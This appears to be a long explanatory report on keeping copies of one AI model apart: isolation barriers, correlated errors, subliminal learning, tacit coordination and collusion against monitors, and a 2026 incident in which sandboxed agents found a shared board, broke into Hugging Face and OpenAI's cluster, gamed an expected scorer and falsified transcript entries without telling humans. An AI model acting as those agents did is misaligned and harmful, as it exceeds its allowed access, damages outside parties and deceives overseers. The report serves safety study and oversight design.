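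This argument seems weak for today's agents. Ten helpers told to find faults in a program share a goal that any of them can serve, and they gain nothing by defeating each other. Salib also points out that identical systems might cooperate unusually well, because each can partly predict the other's plans. Salib does not propose barriers between copies, and it isn't obvious that a fearful AI would want them. It might deny a copy access to its own machine and money, and cut contact to keep secrets from it, but it would also want enough contact to watch the copy and be able to stop it.

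### Five kinds of barrier

A network barrier determines which machines and programs an instance can exchange data with. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) describes, but does not test, a strict version in the company's own product, OpenShell, which gives each agent a private network and blocks any connection that the operator has not allowed. Other arrangements isolate agents less than they appear to. In one of 14 set-ups for testing AI agents that Wu and colleagues examined, every agent had its own container, but the containers joined a common network by default, and the researchers passed three messages from one to another. In another, each run had a separate network, and the same kind of attempt failed. The researchers had supplied the receiving side with the address, so the first result shows that a path existed, but not that agents would find it.

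Agents that can't exchange messages may still share files. An agent can read a note that an earlier one left in a shared folder, even if the two never ran at the same time. In one set-up that Wu and colleagues checked, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace during scoring, so one could overwrite the other's work. The remedy is to give each copy its own folder and long-term memory. Jing and colleagues think such partitions may be more durable than filters that look for suspicious text. They also warn that cleaning up after a false entry is much harder in a shared memory than with a single agent.

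Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use a service. OpenShell gives each agent its own credentials and deletes them along with the agent's sandbox. Separate credentials prevent one copy from using another's access rights and let an operator cut off one copy without disturbing the rest. The protection is weaker if the credentials give access to the same service. In a web-browsing test that Wu and colleagues examined, the agents had separate browsers but used the same websites and accounts, so one run could in principle leave text there for another.

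An operator can also create a barrier by leaving information out of a copy's instructions. For example, the operator can show a second reviewer the code but not the first reviewer's verdict, or give each copy only its own part of a plan. Ordinary sub-agents already work this way. This barrier takes almost no effort to set up, but a copy with a search tool may find what the operator left out, and it may guess that other copies exist.

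Separate hardware is the strongest physical barrier between copies. Containers on one machine normally share the operating system's kernel, and a flaw there can defeat all the software barriers at once. Separate machines remove this weakness. But a sandbox usually contains only an agent's tools, while the model's weights run elsewhere, so agents on different machines may still send their text to the same model service. To separate them completely, an operator would have to load the weights again for every copy and lose much of the saving from sharing them.

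| Barrier | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Direct messages and attacks between copies | Websites and other services that several copies may use |
| Files and memory | Notes in common folders, and the spread of false memories | Shared databases, and reports that a main agent passes on |
| Credentials | One copy's use of another's access rights | Anything a copy's own rights allow, such as writing to a shared account |
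| Information in the instructions | The influence of earlier opinions, and knowledge of the whole plan | Facts a copy can look up or guess, and habits from shared training |
| Separate hardware | Attacks through a shared operating system | A shared model service, network links and shared training |

Even with the strongest barriers in the table, copies have the same weights and therefore many of the same habits and blind spots. Barriers can also leave openings for contact. In two cases in 2026, agents in supposedly separate runs found each other through shared services.

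Many openings in these barriers are deliberate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes closed or partly closed "sandbox economies", in which groups of agents trade with each other under supervision. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the word "permeability" for how much events inside such a sandbox can affect the outside world, and vice versa. It adds that a useful sandbox may never be fully sealed. A single copy also needs an opening to be useful, because somebody has to be able to read its results.

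### What isolation costs

Copies that can't talk to each other lose some of the division of labour that made them useful. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, all using the same amount of computing power. In the isolated teams, the agents worked alone and the system only joined their answers. In teams with a hub, a main agent assigned the work and checked it.

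How much isolation hurt performance depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% on average. Isolated teams scored 57% higher in relative terms, and teams with a hub scored 80.8% higher, reaching 63.1%, so isolated teams got about 70% of the hub teams' gain. On web research, isolated teams did 35% worse than a single agent, while teams whose members could all talk to each other did 9% better. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and isolated teams did worst, scoring 70% lower.

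Kim and colleagues also report that isolated teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a hub. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Contact also added overhead, which was 285% for teams with a hub and 58% for isolated teams, relative to a single agent. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers are probably out of date, but the difference between tasks that divide neatly and tasks that don't seems likely to last.

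When information is divided, there is also a danger that nobody may hold all of it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied this with puzzles that psychologists first used on groups of people. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that one town lies beyond a bridge, that another lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that together rule out the tunnel: a supply truck was heading there, and a large fire has blocked it. The group has to combine these facts to see that it should use the driveway to the hill.

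Across 65 such puzzles and 15 models, agents with partial information chose correctly 8 to 22% of the time before discussion and 30.1% of the time after it. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they mostly discussed what everyone already knew and rarely asked what the others might know. Larger groups did worse. Removing a barrier is therefore not enough to bring scattered facts together, although Li and colleagues found that a simple set of rules for the discussion helped considerably.

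### Fifty copies and one company's accounts

Suppose a company asks an AI system to audit its 50 branches with 50 copies of itself, one per branch. The accounts contain three problems. One branch has recorded a payment without a receipt, two others have both paid the same invoice, and a document at a fourth contains a hidden instruction to treat a certain supplier as already checked.

When the copies have no contact, one copy can find the missing receipt by itself. Each payment of the shared invoice looks normal within its own branch, so the audit misses the duplicate payment unless somebody compares the reports afterwards. The hidden instruction can mislead at most one copy, or 2% of the branches.

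With full contact, there are 1,225 pairs of copies that can talk:

50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225

The two copies that saw the invoice can now discover the duplicate, but only if one of them thinks to mention the invoice number, and the evacuation puzzle suggests that they may not. Meanwhile, the misled copy can tell all the others that the supplier is safe. If each believes it with a probability of 0.4, the low end of the results of Wu and colleagues for inherited tasks, about 20 more copies will be wrong after one round:

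49 × 0.4 ≈ 20

That probability comes from a different kind of task, so the result is only a rough illustration.

With partial contact, the copies can't talk to each other, but each sends a central program a form listing suppliers, invoice numbers, amounts and dates. An ordinary program can sort the 50 lists and find the duplicate in seconds. The form has no field for free text, so the hidden instruction has little chance of reaching other copies. The misled copy may still approve the supplier at its own branch.

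Partial contact looks like the best choice for this audit, but the program finds only the patterns that somebody thought to look for. If the branches were passing the same goods around to make each one look profitable, a form without stock numbers would hide the fraud. The auditors could add an AI agent at the centre that reads full reports and asks follow-up questions, but a hidden instruction that reached this agent could distort the whole audit. They could also have two copies check each branch, which would double the reading, but they should keep each pair apart until both copies have reported.

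### What carries over from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience preventing companies from colluding to fix prices. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods into five groups and look for an AI version of each.

Sanctions on companies have a fairly direct counterpart for AI agents. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for fixing prices. An AI agent can receive a lower score in training, lose some of its tools or lose access to a market. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs learned to collude without being told to, and a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated the collusion.

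Leniency policies reward the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN revealed a cartel it belonged to and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A platform could similarly waive the penalty for the first agent that reports a collusive scheme, or run separate agents whose only task is to find such schemes. It could also monitor and audit agents through logs and random checks, which are easier to arrange for software than for people.

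Market design prevents collusion by changing how participants interact, using methods that are themselves barriers. In a sealed-bid auction, companies can't see each other's offers, so a cartel can't immediately tell which member has broken the agreement. Designers of AI systems can similarly hide agents' actions from each other, give each agent a different part of the information, or change the agents' names regularly. The last group, governance, includes keeping the team that builds the agents away from the controls that detect collusion, and giving people a way to suspend agents quickly.

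Several of these methods need an identifiable culprit that stays the same over time, and with AI systems there often isn't one. If a platform bans "Model A", the model's developer can change it slightly and return with "Model A.1". Investigators may be unable to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused a collusive result. Leniency also depends on cartel members knowing they are in a cartel, but an AI agent may have learned to collude without having anything like this knowledge. Two agents with similar training may also act alike without coordinating, so similar behaviour is poor evidence of collusion.

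These difficulties are greater for copies of one model. Excluding a single copy achieves little if another can start a minute later, and a penalty in training changes the weights for every future copy, whether or not it did anything wrong. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, but copies of one model all come from the same developer. Limits on contact suit copies better because they work even when nobody knows which copy misbehaved.

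The five methods can also interfere with each other. In a conceptual survey that does not test the combined scheme, Idowu and colleagues warn that restricting communication may stop an agent from reporting collusion and may scatter the evidence across systems that are hard to inspect. An operator who blocks communication between copies should therefore make sure each copy can still contact the people in charge.

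## What copies share without communicating, and how they drift apart

Copies run the same weights, so even when they cannot communicate at all, they tend to miss the same faults, and each can guess fairly well what the others will do. But differences in their contexts and any later training can make them behave quite differently.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose a company has five copies of a model check a program for a serious fault, with no contact between them. Each copy misses the fault 10% of the time. If the misses were independent, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases:

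0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

Now suppose half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, perhaps a kind of fault that was rare in the training data. All five copies then miss the fault in about 5% of cases, which is 5,000 times as often as if their misses were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. A sixth copy would hardly help, because it would have the same blind spot. The company also can't detect the problem by testing one copy, since a single copy's error rate is 10% either way. It has to compare the copies' mistakes case by case.

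Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. For 20 copies with a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

At that correlation, even a million copies would count as no more than two, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

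The formula can still make a group look safer than it is. In the example with five reviewers, r is about 0.47, so the five count as 1.7 independent reviewers. That many independent reviewers would all miss the fault about once in 50 cases, but the five copies all miss it once in 20. The formula measures how much adding reviewers steadies their average opinion, but for a serious fault, the company cares more about how often all of them miss it.

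### How alike language models' mistakes are

Researchers have mostly measured shared errors among different models, not among copies of one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculates that the difficulty of some sentence pairs explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

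*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on a second set, between models with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

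*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. It also found that similarity distorts supervision, as all nine AI judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

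These results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and mostly from short questions with fixed answers. The evidence on open-ended writing is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give nearly the same answer to open questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this similarity to the models answering the same prompt, but reports that some remains after correcting for that. Changing the prompt alone also made answers more varied.

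Copies of one model presumably overlap more than any of these pairs, since they share everything training put into the weights. A company that wants an independent second opinion should therefore use a different model, and preferably an ordinary program or a person as well.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits through unrelated training data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the researchers give a "teacher" model an odd trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. In many cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

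Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared origin of the two models. When teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to shift the rest of its behaviour toward the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared origin helps a great deal but is not necessary. In one family of small models, 97% of students picked up the trait more strongly than any control when the teacher was the same model. Only 19% did when the teacher had different starting weights and a different order of training data, and the typical effect in those students was far weaker. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reported that a trait can also pass through an AI judge's scores, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on another model.

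How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the paper's experiments, transfer depended heavily on the size of the add-on and vanished when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million of them.

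A trait can also last through a chain of models, though it weakens. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on numbers generated by the previous one. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, their first students in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. The team had picked two of its three teachers because unusually many of their answers passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

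Subliminal learning requires training, so two running copies can't influence each other this way just by exchanging messages. It matters when a developer trains the next model on the output of many copies. The developer itself then moves data across the barriers between copies, and a filter for suspicious words may let an unwanted habit through.

### Meeting without a message

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can often coordinate without talking. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed where may both go to the main railway station at noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do much better because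 many of them pick 1, 50 or 100.

Copies of a model have an advantage in this game, because the same things seem obvious to all of them. If a model asked for a city names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20%, two separate copies will match 68% of the time without trying:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and about 300 people to name things like a colour, a city or a number. They used three different instructions and counted how often two people, or two instances of the same model, gave the same answer.

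| Instruction | Two people agreed | Two instances of one model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Give the same answer as the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Give a different answer from the other player | 4% | 27% |

Some of this matching is habit, but the models also adjusted to what the game rewarded. They chose the number 1 in about 6% of answers when any number would do, and in 79% when they had to match. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy made little difference.

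Copies are much worse at choosing different answers. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when told to differ. So an operator who wants 50 copies to search 50 different places should assign each copy a place rather than just ask them to spread out. Ballestero and colleagues found that models differed more often if they first wrote a long list of options and then picked one at random.

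Focal points have limits. The models Aharon and colleagues tested often matched or beat people, but did badly when the obvious answer depended on culture, and more reasoning did not help. Focal points also can't convey new information. If one copy finds a password, the others will not learn it just because they think alike, so the copies need somewhere to leave it for each other.

In *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), copies took a quiz in which each held only some of the answers, and all of them could write on a shared wiki that had no search function or list of pages. The rules forbade sharing answers, and nobody told the copies who else was playing. To share answers anyway, they had to think of the same page title, and they often did. In all five models tested in groups of many sizes, this rule-breaking was more common in the largest groups than in pairs. It was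 less common in groups that mixed two or three models, because different models thought of different titles. More capable models did not break the rule more often, and the Claude models in the study hardly broke it. Copies also converged on a shared place in the two incidents of 2026.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Focal points help when copies have the same interests. Coordination is harder when each copy could gain by betraying the other. Suppose two separated copies have both broken a rule, and the operator offers leniency to a copy that reports the violation, as competition authorities do with cartel members. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

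This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy earns more by reporting, whether the other stays silent (5 rather than 3) or reports (1 rather than 0). Standard game theory therefore predicts that both will report, although both would do better if they stayed silent. Game theorists call the silent choice "cooperation", but here it would be collusion against the operator.

But a copy might reason differently if it knows the other player is its copy. Let p be the probability that the other makes the same choice. Silence then earns 3p on average, and reporting earns p + 5 × (1 − p). Silence is the better choice if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. The operator could raise the reward for a lone reporter from 5 points to 20, which would lift the threshold to 91%. But if the copies are certain to choose alike, no reward for a lone reporter is large enough, because neither copy will ever report alone. The operator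 would have to make it better for both to report than for both to stay silent.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because one copy's choice is good evidence of what the other will do, but not under causal decision theory, because neither choice causes the other. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) takes the causal side and argues that defecting is correct in the prisoner's dilemma. However, its version of the dilemma assumes that neither player knows much about how the other decides, while copies of a model may know a good deal about how each other decides.

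How models actually behave matters more for oversight. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the game once and gave them a score from 0 to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and went back to defecting above that. Some models also cooperated when the score was unavailable or was random noise, so their choices were not always based on careful calculation.

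Kundu and colleagues note that a true copy would need the same model, the same rounding of its weights, the same harness and the same instructions, which is rare in practice. They also prove a limit for players who reason in the evidential way. If the similarity between any two of n players is b, the choice they settle on can be worse than the best common choice by at most this share of the range of payoffs:

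1 − bⁿ⁻¹

For two players with a similarity of 95%, that share is 5%, so they are almost sure to do about as well as they could by cooperating. For 50 players with the same similarity, it is 92%, so they are guaranteed almost nothing. In the experiments, cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

### Drexler's proposal and its critics

People may one day want to ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check themselves. They could have a second system check the first, but many safety researchers have assumed that very capable systems would collude. Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that nobody had made an explicit case for this assumption. Collusion is easy between a few similar actors that talk freely and interact repeatedly. Designers can instead use many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and give some of them the job of finding fault with the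 others' answers. They can also limit contact between systems and have each one answer a single question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. A single critic might then be enough to expose a deception. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind would work, so one that fails doesn't refute his argument.

Critics reply that systems much cleverer than their designers would look for a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, and might find one that no designer had thought of. Game theory offers some support for this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simple programs that can read each other's code and cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The opponent doesn't have to be a copy, so diversity alone would not prevent this kind of cooperation. But a barrier can stop systems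 from reading each other's code, and it is far harder to prove anything about the behaviour of a large neural network than about that of a short program.

Another objection is specific to copies. A copy that has to check another copy's deceptive answer may support it without any agreement between them, because it would have given the same answer. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model treat its own copy as a stranger.

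Drexler partly accepts this. Copies will give the same answer to the same question, whether or not it is deceptive, and may back each other up on different questions. So designers should count several copies as one source of information and use different systems as author and critic. But some measures work even on copies. A barrier prevents any plan that depends on newly discovered information, and copies without a shared clock can't coordinate the timing of their actions. Testers can also save a copy's state and run it many times with different inputs to catch it in a lie. Drexler thinks relying on a single system, as many other safety plans do, is riskier than any of these problems with copies.

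Drexler is right only if designers can build systems that differ in the ways that matter, the barriers hold, and at least one critic is able and willing to report a deception. The studies of correlated errors count against the first condition, though less than they might seem to. A critic with the same blind spot as the author will miss an honest mistake, but it may still expose a lie, because it can share the author's blind spots without sharing its goals. The lower rate of rule-breaking in mixed groups supports Drexler, as does *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which found that models from different companies vary in how they cooperate.

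The critics' argument requires the systems to have goals beyond the question in front of them, and those goals must be similar enough for collusion to benefit all of them. Each system must also predict the others well enough to risk colluding without asking first. This seems plausible for copies of one model, if they have such goals at all, but much less plausible for models with different training.

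Drexler expects collusion to get harder as more actors have to take part, while Tan and colleagues saw more of it in larger groups. They are describing collusion with different requirements. In the quiz, a copy needed help from only one other, whereas Drexler has in mind a deception that fails if a single participant refuses to join in. An operator can make the second situation more likely by giving every reviewer its own channel to a human and acting on a single report, but this also produces more false alarms.

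### How copies drift apart

Identical copies start to differ as soon as they read different things. For example, one small model got better at installing other models once it had notes from earlier instances. A developer that tested it without the notes would have underestimated what a copy that had them could do.

Changing a model's instructions can hide a trait as well as add one. Most products place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen model a subliminal liking for wolves while it had its usual system prompt. It then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for an untreated model. Vo and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tenth generation of owl-loving models. Without the usual prompt, these models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal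 activity still showed the trait on every question. A tester who used the wrong prompt and looked only at the answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

Neither study involved dangerous behaviour, but the problem for safety testing is the same. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the situations it might meet. A test in one situation will miss this 98% of the time. If 50 copies then go to work in 50 unrelated situations, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does the harmful thing:

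1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Later training makes a test outdated in a different way. A result for the original model is at best a good guess about a copy that a customer has fine-tuned. Long-term memory can have a similar effect more gradually and without any training, so there may be no obvious moment to test again.

Drift has some advantages for oversight. Ballestero and colleagues found that instances agreed less when each played a different invented person, so varied instructions may make copies slightly better as independent reviewers and slightly worse at coordinating without communicating. But a persona changes which answer a copy thinks of first, and it probably does much less to correct a blind spot in the weights that the copies share.

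### What counts as one AI

It isn't obvious whether 50 copies of an AI system are one system or 50. *The Pando Problem*, an essay by the researcher Jan Kulveit, compares this to a question in biology. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. If someone cuts down one trunk, the others stay standing, so each is an individual in a way, but biologists can also treat the whole grove as a single organism.

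Kulveit lists several things that people might mean by "an AI": a single conversation, all instances of one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and general manner through updates. They might also mean a character, such as the helpful assistant that a company trains its model to play. One set of weights can produce several characters, and with enough examples a developer could probably train a different model to play the same one. Each of these meanings suits a different practical question.

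| What counts as one AI | What its parts share | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | A context | What has this copy read, and what is it doing now? |
| All instances of one set of weights | Habits and blind spots | How many independent opinions do these copies provide? |
| A model family | A name and a similar manner | Does last year's safety test still apply? |
| A character | Goals and style | Could the same behaviour return on another model? |

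Many safety plans have one AI system monitor another and assume that the two are separate agents. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence with each other. A real fight is hard because the brain moving each hand knows what the other is about to do. Copies separated by a barrier know less about each other, but Kulveit thinks they might still act together if each expects systems like itself to behave in a certain way and uses that expectation to guide its own behaviour.

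This remains a conjecture, and the essay also warns against seeing more unity than there is. People usually keep their goals from one day to the next, while a model's behaviour can change with a few lines of text. Kulveit advises checking whether a safety plan still works under each answer to what counts as one AI. For example, having one copy review another's code works well if every instance is a separate individual, but badly if all the instances running on the same weights are one individual.

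## Two cases in 2026 where separated agents found one another

In two cases in the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents contacted one another although the company had meant each agent to work alone. In one case, the agents wrote to each other on old public wikis. In the other, they set up a message board inside OpenAI's network and went on to break into Hugging Face, the company that runs the public library of open-weight models. The barriers that failed were between copies that a developer had launched, and neither group copied itself to new machines.

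### Impossible tasks and a message board

On 7 July, OpenAI started running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test without several of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability.

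Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into using the flaw the task specifies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and from their transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

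All the sandboxes downloaded software from the same internal service, which left a path between them. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the path to leave a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, though most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of them were copies of each other.

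Within hours, the agents could produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting its flag. Instead, the group spent days trying to fool the check they expected. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so none could report back to the others that submitting the flag was enough.

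### A successor, assignments and risky experiments

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent took over as the main organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this organiser. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

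The successor in this handover was another run of a task that OpenAI had started several times, and no copying took place. It became a successor only because it read a file, which let it continue the work after the agent that had begun it ran out of budget.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", ask others to pause with the word HOLD, or block a plan with VETO. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner did not answer. A teammate hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work this well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody did. After one agent accidentally posed as another, at least 19 agents began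 to use digital signatures, but at least one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a dangerous test and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would save "hundreds". The volunteer seems to have run the experiment.

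The volunteers usually had little to lose, so this was less of a sacrifice than it looks. Many had seen their flag too early and assumed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after deciding that its own prospects were probably "near zero" anyway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other AI systems' attempts at such tests, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face account passwords that someone had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. The next day, agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and about 700 took part over the whole attack. They ran programs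 on dozens of Hugging Face servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private collections of code.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended them but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained control of a research cluster on 19 July. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

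To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI instead calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But many of the agents already had the flag, so wanting answers can't alone explain why they continued for days. OpenAI also accepts that many of them continued because of their ideas about the scorer.

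The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. A few refused to take part. When an agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person, and no email went out. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. One wrote that there was no user it could notify. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated the group as the authority. OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to report a problem, but they also did not look for one.

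Some agents also tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the false entries they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the company means a different set of logs. The distinction matters because people can only oversee a large population of agents through its records.

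### How far to trust the reconstruction

Wijk and colleagues planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days. After the first two days, they had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of roughly 1,300 covered a little over 90%. The investigators learned that agents had falsified some entries only once they had this larger set, so they would have missed one of their most important findings if the inquiry had ended on schedule.

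OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, including the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out most of the earlier activity during training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

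Another weakness is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because three people could not read so much text. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

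The counts of messages and of agents on the board are more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers or the breakdown of motives. The counts come mostly from simple text searches, which anyone with the data could repeat, while the other two findings depend on an AI system's judgement. The data also includes only agents that had some contact with the board, so it can't show how the tens of thousands of others dealt with impossible tasks.

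### Eighteen thousand messages on public wikis

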